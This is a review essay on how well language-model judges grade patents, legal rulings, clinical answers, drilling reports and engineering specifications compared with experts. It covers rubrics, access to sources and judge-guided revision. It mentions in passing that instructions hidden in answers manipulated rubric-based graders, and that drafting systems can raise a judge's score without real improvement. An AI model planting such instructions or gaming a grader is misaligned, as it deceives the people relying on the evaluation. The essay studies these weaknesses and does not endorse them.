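The overall correlation of 0.717, which suggests a useful judge, comes mainly from the figures and disclosure dimensions. On the other three dimensions, the correlations are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The overall score can hide this because drafts that differ widely on one dimension will also differ in their mean, whatever their scores on the others. The drafts probably differed most on figures and disclosure. The judge's scores for both rose with the time a system spent on drafting (correlations of 0.79 and 0.68), while its scores for claims did not (0.02).

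Figures may be easier to grade because a careful reader can check them on the page. In one report on a draft, the judge gave the figures an 8 because all 20 were present, legible and largely consistent with the description. It gave prosecution resilience a 6, noting that it had made only a targeted search of earlier work and that the risk of an obviousness objection remained. An examiner's view on obviousness depends on that earlier work, most of which is not in the draft. The judge did look beyond the surface, finding faults of substance that included leftover placeholders and a claim with doubtful support.

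On every dimension except claim strength, the judge scored virtually every draft at or above the attorney's score. This follows from the average error and the score bias, which are the same to two decimal places on those dimensions. The excess was largest for disclosure, where a description that the attorney gave a 4 would typically get about 7.4 from the judge. On the judge's scale, a 4 means significant deficiencies and a 7 means generally solid. The rubric treats missing disclosure as especially serious because an applicant cannot safely add it after filing.

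Claim strength has the opposite pattern, with almost no score bias but no useful ranking. Suppose the attorney gives four drafts a 5, a 6, a 6 and a 7, and the judge's averages for them are 6.0, 6.2, 5.8 and 6.0. Both graders average 6, so the score bias is zero. But the judge gives the attorney's best and worst drafts the same score, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0. Score bias depends only on the graders' averages, so it can be low even when the judge can't tell the drafts apart.

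With so little correlation, the average error could be as small as 0.32 only if both graders kept their claim scores within a narrow range. The claims in all 22 drafts may have been about equally good, which would have left little to rank, and a second attorney might have done no better. Even so, a firm could not have used these scores to choose the draft with the best claims. The result also fits G-Eval's weak performance on patent claims in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

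The judge scored most of the AI systems above the skilled human drafter, particularly on disclosure and figures, the two dimensions with the largest score bias. The ranking still holds if the judge inflated all scores equally, but if it inflated the scores of machine-written drafts more, some or all of their lead could be an error. The comparison with the attorney does not separate human from machine drafts, so it can't show which happened.

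### Letting the judge guide revisions

Developers also use judges to improve documents, by passing the judge's criticisms back to the system that wrote the draft. Koike-Akino and colleagues tried this on nine inventions over four rounds. For comparison, they asked the same systems to improve their drafts without the judge's report. They ran both versions on GPT-5.6 Sol, once at its fastest setting, with little reasoning, and once at a much slower one.

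| Setting | First draft | After revision without the report | After revision with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast ("Instant") | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Slow ("Extra-High") | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

With the judge's feedback, the fast setting's revisions scored nearly as high as the slow setting's did without it. However, revising without feedback produced 70% of the fast setting's gain, and the feedback added 0.38 points.

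None of this shows that the patents improved, because the same judge wrote the advice and graded the result. A drafting system can raise its score by following the judge's advice, whether or not the changes would matter to an attorney. On three of the five dimensions, the judge's scores had no measurable relation to the attorney's, so a rise on those is very weak evidence of improvement. The judge's score of 6.71 may also be too high. If its scores exceed the attorney's by as much on the revised drafts as on the 22 that the attorney saw, a 6.71 corresponds to about 4.9 from the attorney, and the rubric describes even a 5 as "not comfortably filing-ready". Scores from the attorney before and after revision would answer the question, but Koike-Akino and colleagues report none. They warn against treating the gains as professional improvement.

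Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026), in *DTScribe*, tested a similar loop on documents about digital twins, which are software models that exchange data with a physical system such as an incubator or a crane. They measured the outcome separately from the judge's scores. The DTScribe program reads the documents, describes 21 characteristics of the digital twin, and converts the descriptions into a formal model of components and their connections. In one version, a judge scores each description from 1 to 5 and sends back any that score below 4, at most twice.

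The judge, an open model called GLM-4.7, made little difference to accuracy. The researchers ran the program on five papers with six language models, 25 times for each setting. They counted a description as accurate if at least two of the three researchers agreed that the program had correctly recognised whether the paper covered that characteristic. The loop raised accuracy by 2.11% on average and lengthened a full run from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds.

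The judge also did not consistently improve the formal models. Averaged over the five papers, the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss eventually produced a valid formal model in 88.8% of runs, both with and without the judge. With the judge, the 120-billion-parameter version improved from 76.0% to 84.8%, while Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, fell from 67.2% to 61.6%. A logic checker that reported the exact errors in each formal model helped much more. Over up to four rounds of repair, it raised the smaller gpt-oss's success rate by an average of 39.6 percentage points. However, this comparison favours the checker, because the checker was also used to decide whether a run had succeeded.

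DTScribe is modest evidence for the critics. The first descriptions were already 71% to 99% accurate, which left the judge little to fix in some papers, and no expert checked its scores from 1 to 5. Fiter and colleagues suggest that the judge may favour polished writing and miss complex technical relations, but they did not test this explanation for their results.

### High marks for failing work

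The largest gap between a model judge and experts comes from a Polish legal exam. Candidates for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, have to write a ruling on a case they have not seen before. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the much smaller Polish model Bielik write rulings under exam conditions, then submitted them to the official examining committee.

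They also had GPT-4o judge the rulings. They gave it the correct legal analysis of the case and criteria based on the committee's official documentation, and told it to mark as critically as a senior member of the profession would. Each cell in the table gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
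| Factual analysis (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Structure of the ruling (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total, with one further criterion (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three rulings failed with the committee and passed easily with GPT-4o. The committee found that the models had cited articles of law that do not exist and misapplied real ones. GPT-4.1 had also built its reasoning around a legal problem that was not in the case. Yet GPT-4o gave each ruling 28 out of 30 for its use of the law. A lack of legal knowledge does not fully explain these scores, because its prompt contained the correct analysis and the relevant articles.

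Karp and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o overvalued style and length. The committee members said that GPT-4.1's ruling had impressed them too at first glance, and that it looked legitimate until one read it carefully. But that doesn't explain why GPT-4o gave 85 to Bielik's ruling, which the committee found so terse that it was hard to understand and marked 3 out of 10 for language. GPT-4o's totals also ranged over only 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's, and it ranked a different ruling first. It seems to have barely distinguished between the documents, which is a more basic failure than overvaluing style and length.

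Other judges are too harsh. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with six clinicians in Rwanda on answers to clinical questions from community health workers. Language models and other clinicians had written the answers. The six clinicians appear to be the senior doctors described in an earlier study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, who each had at least three years' experience. Grading these answers takes professional knowledge, though they are not technical documents like a patent or a specification.

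The clinicians and judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was very lenient, with odds of giving a higher score 5.81 times the clinicians'. Claude Opus 4.1 was close to the clinicians, at 0.88 times their odds, and GPT-5 was much harsher, at 0.33 times. The judges in SLR-Eval also erred on the strict side, so leniency is a fault of particular judges in particular tasks.

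However, Claude's good average hid errors on individual criteria, as the critics would expect. It was too lenient on some and too harsh on others, and these errors largely cancelled out. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs, with 95% probability. Claude met this standard on only four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma, Google's medical model, met it on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini on one and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on none.

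### What experts notice and judges reward

Researchers had seen signs of this with much older judge models. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field. GPT-4, acting as the judge, chose between the same pairs of answers, as did ten lay people for each field.

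| Raw agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.28 in dietetics and 0.20 in mental health, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 between experts. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert helped slightly, but each field had only 25 questions, so a gain of four percentage points may reflect a single question.

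GPT-4's agreement was high with lay people but lower with specialists, a gap MT-Bench could not have revealed because its graders were mostly students. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, since developers mostly tune their models on lay people's preferences. They did not test this, but it would explain why GPT-4's agreement with lay people fell to 76% when it was told to act as an expert.

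The graders' explanations show where the experts and GPT-4 disagreed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. Dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to advice that could hurt someone with diabetes. GPT-4's explanations often didn't mention such problems and repeated details from the answers. GPT-4 also tended to treat detailed answers as clear, whereas the experts often preferred a short answer that a client could follow.

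The Rwandan study measured this preference for longer answers in newer models. For each unit of extra length on a standardised scale, the clinicians' odds of giving a higher score rose by a factor of 1.20. The factor was the same for GPT-5 and slightly lower for MedGemma, at 1.11, but 1.98 for GPT-OSS, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. Longer answers may well be better on average, but the clinicians gave much less credit for length than these last three judges did on the same answers. All the judges except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content, but they were not similarly lenient about missing information.

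These results complicate the choice of a judge. Claude came closest to the clinicians' average scores but responded far more strongly to length than they did, while GPT-5 was much too harsh but treated length as the clinicians did. A developer can correct a constant bias by adding or subtracting points, but this would not remove Claude's preference for long answers. A drafting system that revised its work to raise its score from Claude would learn to write more.

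The evidence about polished writing is weaker. The Polish committee reported being taken in by GPT-4.1's ruling, but that is an impression, and it concerns human readers. The patent judge scored disclosure and figures far too high even though its rubric warned against polish, but polish is only one possible reason. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers would need to improve the prose of a flawed document, leave every error in place and see whether the score rose. InsightPro's experiment with expanded research ideas came close, but the expansion added detail as well as style.

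Clinicians in the Rwandan study saw possible demographic bias in some answers, but the language models acting as judges gave almost every answer a perfect score on that criterion. Using several judges would not have helped here, because they made the same mistake. Average kappa was 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two clinicians, and only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, so the judges shared some views that the clinicians disagreed with. The best panel of judges that Williams and colleagues put together matched the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone.

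The clinicians were an imperfect standard, since their own kappa was low. They were also much more likely to give high scores to answers by other clinicians (odds ratio 2.65). Those answers may have been better, or the clinicians may have preferred a familiar style, which is similar to the fault that critics find in language model judges.

### One attorney, few documents and older models

The patent result depends on one attorney. The study therefore cannot show how well two attorneys would agree about claim strength or prosecution resilience, and a correlation near zero between them might be normal. It also cannot distinguish a generous judge from a severe attorney, so part of the 1.85-point gap may reflect this attorney's standards. But general severity would not explain why the judge ranked figures well and claims badly. Koike-Akino and colleagues acknowledge the limits of using one attorney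 and call for more practitioners.

The sample is also small. By the usual approximation, the correlation of 0.042 for prosecution resilience is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.39 to 0.46, and the overall correlation of 0.717 with anything from 0.42 to 0.87. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 22 drafts came from only ten source reports, so several must describe the same invention. The study is good evidence against a strong correlation on prosecution resilience, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

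The Polish study covered only three rulings and one judge, and the committee knew that AI had written the rulings. Legal restrictions on the exam questions made a blind test impossible. The committee said the rulings were so poor that knowing this made no difference, but that claim is hard to verify. Still, prejudice is unlikely to explain the 77-point gap on Bielik's ruling, and whether an article of law exists is a question of fact.

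Another reply is that most of these judges, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are out of date, and even the Rwandan judges date from 2025. Their age weakens the older results considerably, but newer judges have had similar trouble. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 rank AI tools by their answers to real medical questions, and compared their rankings with those of clinical specialists. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the order of the rest. The average Kendall's tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. The judges also reported more extreme differences between the tools than the specialists did.

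Some judges do match experts in specialised fields, which is the best reply to this case. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, though it varied widely with the task, the rubric and the model. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians sorted an AI system's answers to patients' questions about surgery into the same four categories. They agreed on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.852, and the judge was neither more lenient nor harsher overall. But sorting answers into four defined categories is a narrower task than deciding whether a competitor could design around a patent claim, and the patent judge's scores were no help on claims.

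## The case that the rubric and the evidence shown decide reliability

The judges in SLR-Eval graded against points that maintainers had already made, while the judge in *Vibe Patenting* had to decide for itself what makes a patent claim strong. A third view is that differences like this explain much of the gap between the good results and the bad ones. A grade depends on the grading procedure as well as the model. The procedure includes the rubric, the material the judge reads alongside the document, the verdicts it may give and the way a developer combines them. If so, there is no general answer to whether GPT-5, say, can grade specifications, because the same model may do well under one procedure and badly under another. Researchers can test this view by varying the procedure and the model separately. Changing the procedure should alter agreement with experts more than changing the model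 does.

### Drilling reports

The crew of an oil rig records its work in a Daily Drilling Report, a series of short entries full of depths, tool names and pressures. The paper *LiveDrill* describes a system that automates these reports by monitoring the rig's sensors, detecting when one activity ends and another begins, and writing an entry for each. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues studied how closely language-model judges agree with human experts about the quality of such entries.

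One of their examples shows what the judge has to notice. The table sets out the two entries in plain words.

| Detail | Reference entry | Generated entry |
|---|---|---|
| Main operation | lowering equipment into the hole | same |
| Equipment | 12¼-inch rotary steerable assembly | 12½-inch motor |
| Depth | 6,213 to 6,401 feet | 6,250 to 6,350 feet |
| Second activity | flushing the last length of pipe down with fluid | drilling |

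Benzine and colleagues compared three ways of grading. In the simplest, the judge model received brief instructions and returned one score. In the second, it was told to act as an impartial drilling expert and apply eight weighted criteria, and it returned a whole number from 0 to 10 with a short reason. A match on the main operation counted for 50%, and a match on the remaining details, such as fluid losses or a tight hole, counted for 6.25%. The third method also used several criteria, but a program outside the model combined the scores.

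Only models with 70 billion parameters or more tracked the field's constraints effectively. For these models, detailed instructions drawn from the experts' own practice worked substantially better than the simple prompt. Even among larger judges, the prompt and the method of combining scores greatly affected reliability.

Smaller judges failed to enforce exact numbers and terms despite having the criteria. A detailed rubric could even make their grading less reliable, because a judge that accepts 12½ inches for 12¼ scores that criterion wrongly, and the error then enters the weighted total. The study therefore supports the third view only for models capable enough to apply the rubric.

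Benzine and colleagues recommend calculating totals outside the model because a judge can grade every criterion correctly and still add up the scores wrongly. A program applies the same weights every time, and an expert can inspect the separate scores. But the program cannot correct badly chosen weights. If the main operation carries half the marks, the generated entry in the table could score at least 5 out of 10 despite having the wrong tool and the wrong depths. That weighting may be reasonable for comparing two drafting systems, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether an entry can go into the report.

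### What the judge can see

The drilling study varied the instructions, whereas Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept the judge and its instructions the same and varied the material it was given. They used seven public datasets of machine-written text, including news summaries, translations, arithmetic solutions and answers drawn from retrieved passages. In one condition, the judge was given only the text. In the other, it was also given the source, meaning the passages, article or instructions that the text had to respect.

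In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that its passages did not include the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. Once the judge could read the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash. The first row of the table gives their *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of faulty claims they flagged and the share of sound claims they left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The second row gives their F1 scores for locating errors that human annotators had marked.

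| Range across the three judges | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on 1,100 factual claims | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |
| F1 for errors in answers | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |

On both tests, the worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it. A judge can hardly detect a contradiction with a passage it has never seen, and the experiments also showed that the more expensive model's general knowledge did almost nothing to make up for the missing passage.

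Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also found that changing the judge makes little difference. They gave the same criteria to three language models and two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. The decision models were far cheaper and often about as accurate. When Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also made those errors.

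However, giving the judge more material does not always help. When Kumar and colleagues gave it a source that belonged to a different text, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. In a separate experiment, giving the judge only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, preserved 98% of its ability to find errors, though it made slightly more false complaints. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

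In the same experiment, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points, while written requirements that spelled out what counted as an error mainly reduced false complaints. A developer with a good rubric and no source would therefore get a judge that makes fewer false complaints but still misses most of the errors it missed before.

Showing the judge the source may help less when the source is long. On summaries of long documents, the full source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge could not use a text of that length. An engineering report can run to hundreds of pages, so a developer would probably have to find the passages relevant to each criterion before grading.

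### Revising on the judge's advice

Koike-Akino and colleagues passed their patent judge's criticisms back to the drafting system, but then used the same judge to grade the revised drafts. Kumar and colleagues avoided this circularity in a similar loop by checking the revised texts automatically. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed, questions answered correctly and arithmetic problems solved, before and after one revision.

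| Feedback before revising | Instructions | Questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from the automatic checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Advice from the judge without the source made responses much worse at following instructions. After reading it, the writing model fixed 90 faults but broke 331 things that had been right. When simply asked to revise, the model fixed 98 and broke 56. The loss also grew with repetition, and on a smaller set of responses the share of instructions followed fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds.

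This test was extreme because the judge had not seen the instructions at all. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a milder version, in which the judge saw the user's general request but not the detailed constraints. The share of instructions followed still fell by 8 percentage points.

The choice of judge mattered more in these loops than it had for finding errors. The figures with the source come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which raised correct answers to questions by about 1 point and lowered arithmetic by 2. With the same material, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised correct answers by 16 points and arithmetic by 6. Judges needed the source to give useful advice, but the source alone was not enough.

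Kumar and colleagues also tested a grader that isn't a large language model. It uses a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another to build a graph linking each claim in a text to the sentences that support or contradict it. On 390 answers, this *entailment graph* found 92.7% of the marked errors, against 91.5% for Gemini with the same source, and produced a quarter fewer false positives. But on summaries that reworded their source, it flagged 92% of the correct ones as faulty. That would be a serious weakness for patents, where examiners have to accept different words for the same element.

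Kumar and colleagues tested 81 numerical predictions derived from their theory, and only 32 met the threshold they had set in advance. The contrast between judges with and without the source held up much better across datasets and models. None of the seven datasets contains patents or engineering reports, so these effects may differ in size for such documents.

### One score or many criteria

Broad criteria leave the judge free to look at some parts of a document and ignore others. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for long research reports, uses specific criteria partly for this reason. It also gives judges an expert's guidance on each task, because they may not recognise subtle errors in a specialised field. Fiter and colleagues suspect that judges are better at simple checks, such as whether a source supports a statement, than at combining several considerations into one quality score.

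A developer can also write many criteria and still ask for one score. *Prosa* (2026) calls this *holistic scoring*. The judge reads the criteria only as background, so the developer doesn't get a verdict on each one.

The best direct comparisons come from law exams, which, like technical documents, rely on exact terms. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports a test of GPT-5 on German exams. Giving the model the sample solution and the grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, measured by a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. The scheme helped more than the solution did. But the test used only 87 exam scripts, and the same additions lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1, a newer model.

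In a second study in Nagl's survey, GPT-5 graded 205 scripts from four American law exams. Its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt and 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. Asking it to score each element of the rubric separately brought no further gain. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found little difference between giving judges one criterion at a time and giving them the whole rubric at once. So the benefit seems to come more from the content of the criteria than from splitting up the grading.

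A third legal study, by contrast, found that graders did worse with rubrics than when they compared answers in pairs. Attorneys graded answers that a model had deliberately written at three levels of quality. Their judgements correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared pairs, but at only 0.15 when they used rubrics. GPT-5.4's correlations were 0.38 with pairs and 0.20 with rubrics. Nagl points out that nobody had checked those rubrics against graded answers, and that the three levels differed in every respect, which makes them easy to rank by overall impression. Still, a developer who only needs to know which of two drafts is better may not need a rubric.

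### Two verdicts or three

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, tested whether to let judges award partial credit. Nine people and three judges graded 303 research reports written by AI agents. With the verdicts "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", the judges' macro-F1 against the human graders was 0.53 to 0.57. With only two verdicts, it was 0.72 to 0.76.

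Much of this gain comes from the method, and the judges may have understood the reports no better. Sharma and colleagues got the two-verdict results by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which erases any disagreement between those two verdicts. Macro-F1 also tends to be lower with three options, because a guess is less likely to be right.

Two levels still have practical advantages. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses yes-or-no verdicts because people can reproduce them, whereas partial credit requires a scale and more subjective decisions about where each level begins. If a partial success matters, the rubric's author can usually split the criterion in two. For example, a requirement that a pump has a flow rate and a pressure limit becomes one criterion for the flow rate and another for the pressure limit.

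Nagl adds that "not met" should stay separate from "not applicable" and "uncertain". A criterion about charging does not apply to a specification for a machine with no battery, and a judge that can only answer yes or no would have to give a false answer.

### Weights, penalties and fatal errors

Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight from −5 to +5. A negative weight marks an error, and the document loses those points if the error is present. The formula is

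score = (sum of each weight × its verdict) / (sum of the positive weights)

where the verdict is 1, 0.5 or 0. Suppose a report satisfies a criterion worth 5, partially satisfies one worth 3, and commits an error worth −4. Its score is (5 + 1.5 − 4) / 8 = 0.31. Without the penalty it would be 0.81. Sharma and colleagues' experiments on rubric design covered examples and rewording, so they do not show whether these particular weights bring the scores closer to human ones.

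Some errors should fail a document regardless of its other merits. In the study by Karp and colleagues, GPT-4o passed Polish rulings that contained such "cardinal errors". Nagl recommends that a rubric define these errors in advance and set either a deduction or a cap on the grade for them, though no one has tested whether this would have changed GPT-4o's marks.

A written rule may not be enough if the judge also decides the final result. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge comparing two pieces of code under a criterion that required a complete replacement for an existing function. The judge noted that one answer failed this criterion but still chose it because its explanation was better. A program that rejected any answer with a failed essential criterion would not have made this mistake.

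### With or without a reference

A reference can help or harm, depending on whether the task has one right answer. Kumar and colleagues tested both cases.

| What the judge saw with the text | Balanced accuracy, news summaries | Balanced accuracy, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

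Each factual question had one correct answer, so a reference was enough to judge a response. But two good summaries of an article can select different facts, and the judge tended to flag any sentence that the reference did not contain. It flagged 70% of correct sentences when it had both the article and the reference, compared with 31% when it had the article alone. The judge seems to have compared the two summaries, which is easier than searching the article, though this is only Kumar and colleagues' interpretation.

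A drilling entry is more like the factual questions, because the crew either reached 6,401 feet or did not. Several designs can meet the same need, so a design specification is more like the summaries. It is therefore safer to give the judge the customer's requirements and the relevant standards, without a reference specification.

### Who writes the criteria

Zhang and colleagues compared criteria written by people with criteria written by the judge. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers to general, coding and scientific tasks, mostly choosing pairs in which the worse answer looked better or contained hidden errors of reasoning. Human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the answers. The table shows how often four of the judges picked the better answer.

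| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

GPT-4o-mini, an old, cheap model, did better with human criteria than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own. Generating more criteria or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap. This is some of the strongest evidence for the third view, although the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better answer also looks better.

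In one task, a user asked for a program to convert every possible SQL query into another query language. The human rubric required the answer to admit that this was unrealistic and to define a workable subset. The model's rubric required particular programming tools and was written as if the task were possible. The judge that used the model's rubric rejected an honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover every case. Engineers face the same kind of problem when they receive an impossible specification.

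Models can also make good criteria worse by rewriting them. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their human-written criteria with qualifications and examples, macro-F1 fell by 15 to 22 points. They suggest that the additions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

Models write better criteria when they have expert material to work from. In the usual baseline, described in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge writes four to seven questions from the task alone. For SLR-Eval, by contrast, models drafted the criteria from the maintainers' discussions and people checked them. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates criteria for financial research with expert guidance, reproduced between 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria on three benchmarks, counting only those with the right expected value. A competing method covered more of the experts' criteria when the values were ignored,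 but on all three benchmarks its ranking of the answers agreed least with the ranking from the experts' rubric. For a technical document, a criterion that requires the report to state the maximum pressure is much weaker than one that requires it to state a maximum of 3,500 psi.

### Examples

The simplest example is a few words inside a criterion, such as the name of a study that would count as suitable evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that adding such examples raised macro-F1 by one to four points, a useful gain but far smaller than the loss from having a model rewrite the criteria.

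Examples of graded work do not seem able to replace a rubric. Nagl reports a study in which open models graded students' answers in German criminal law with examples but no rubric or sample solution. Their grades had a near-zero or negative correlation with the human grades. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instead uses examples to develop the criteria, by comparing expert writing with a model's writing. This comparison is unlikely to reveal useful criteria if the human writing is weak and the model is strong.

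### Turning "technically coherent" into five criteria

Suppose a rubric's only criterion is "the specification is technically coherent", and a judge has to apply it to this short specification for refilling a water tank. The parts are a 1,000-litre tank, a pump, a level sensor and a controller.

1. The controller starts the pump when the level sensor reads 30% and stops it at 90%.
2. The pump delivers 40 litres a minute.
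3. The pump refills the tank from 30% to 90% within 10 minutes.
4. The controller closes the inlet valve when the pump stops.
5. The controller stops the pump promptly if the pump overheats.

The text is clear and orderly, and a judge could easily give it 4 out of 5. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that also uses rubrics, recommends clear, measurable and independent criteria that each test only one thing. The table applies that advice.

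| Criterion (yes or no) | What it catches here |
|---|---|
| Every component in the requirements appears in the parts list | The inlet valve is missing from the list |
| Every time limit is a number with a unit | "Promptly" could mean one second or one minute |
| At the stated flow rate, the pump can refill the tank in the stated time | 600 litres at 40 litres a minute takes 15 minutes, not 10 |
| A listed component measures every condition the controller responds to | Nothing measures the pump's temperature |
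| The specification states what happens if the level sensor stops sending readings | It says nothing about this |

The draft fails all five. A drafting system could then correct it by adding the valve and a temperature sensor to the list, raising the flow to 60 litres a minute, and requiring the pump to stop within two seconds if it overheats and to stop if no reading arrives for 30 seconds. The new version would get full marks.

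It could still flood the building if the level sensor jams and keeps reporting 50%. Readings would continue to arrive, so the last criterion would offer no protection and the controller would never stop the pump. An experienced engineer might spot this at once and add a maximum running time, but no criterion would lead the judge to check for it. The judge would also miss two other possible faults because it has not been shown the evidence. The building's water supply might provide only 45 litres a minute, or the customer might need a permanent reserve of 500 litres, when the pump does not start until 300 remain. The judge would need the site survey and the customer's brief to catch these, as well as criteria that refer to them.

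### Valid alternatives, unforeseen faults and expert labour

The same rubric could also mark down a better design. A mechanical float valve closes by itself when the tank is full, so a specification with one needs no level sensor and might fail the fifth criterion for not discussing sensor failure. Nagl describes this problem in law exams, where a candidate may take a defensible route that makes later steps unnecessary. Counting the missing steps as failures penalises the candidate, but removing them from the total can give a shorter answer full marks. Whoever sets the standard must decide how the two routes compare, and an answer that takes a route nobody foresaw should go to a human examiner.

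Follow-on errors, which result from an earlier mistake, are also difficult to grade. An engineer who misreads a tank's volume may then calculate the flow rate and the filling time correctly from the wrong figure, and a rubric with independent criteria could deduct marks three times. German exam law forbids counting the original mistake twice. Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders on alternative solutions or follow-on errors.

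One remedy for faults that no one foresaw is to reserve a small part of the grade for overall judgement. Nagl suggests up to a tenth of the points, with a written reason each time. This would let a grader report the jammed sensor, but it brings back the open-ended judgement that the criteria were meant to replace.

The choice of model still matters. *Aligning Autoresearch* calls the judge's quality "just as important" as the rubric, because weak judges could not tell expert writing from a model's even when given the rubric. In RubricBench, human criteria raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 73%, but stronger judges reached about 85% with the same criteria. A rubric also does not protect a judge from a document written to deceive it. Nagl cites a test in which instructions hidden in the answers manipulated rubric-based graders in 57% of attacks.

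The last objection is that a rubric still requires experts' work, which shifts from grading documents to writing the rubric. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human labour for 101 tasks, or about 28 hours per task, including writing the tasks. Its contributors had strong scientific or technical backgrounds but were not necessarily specialists in each task's field. A Chinese legal benchmark in Nagl's survey needed about three expert hours per task.

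Writing a rubric saves time only if enough documents share it. If the rubric takes 28 hours to write and an expert would need two hours to grade each document by hand, it saves time only after the fourteenth document, even if nobody has to check the judge's verdicts. A company that grades hundreds of drilling entries against the same eight criteria will pass that point quickly. A patent attorney may never reach it, because each invention needs new criteria for what its claims must cover.

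## Whether results on news summaries carry over to technical documents

A firm that cannot afford to test a judge on its own documents has to rely on other people's tests, most of which used news summaries. Those results apply to a patent or an engineering report only if the qualities that make a good news summary also matter in the technical document, the judge can detect them there, and the document's greater length makes little difference.

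The available studies give reasons to doubt all three. On news, judges clearly beat older automatic measures such as ROUGE, but on patent claims and some longer documents this lead shrinks or disappears. Most of these studies used small or old models, so today's best judges might do better, but developers should not assume that results on news will carry over.

### What matters in each kind of document

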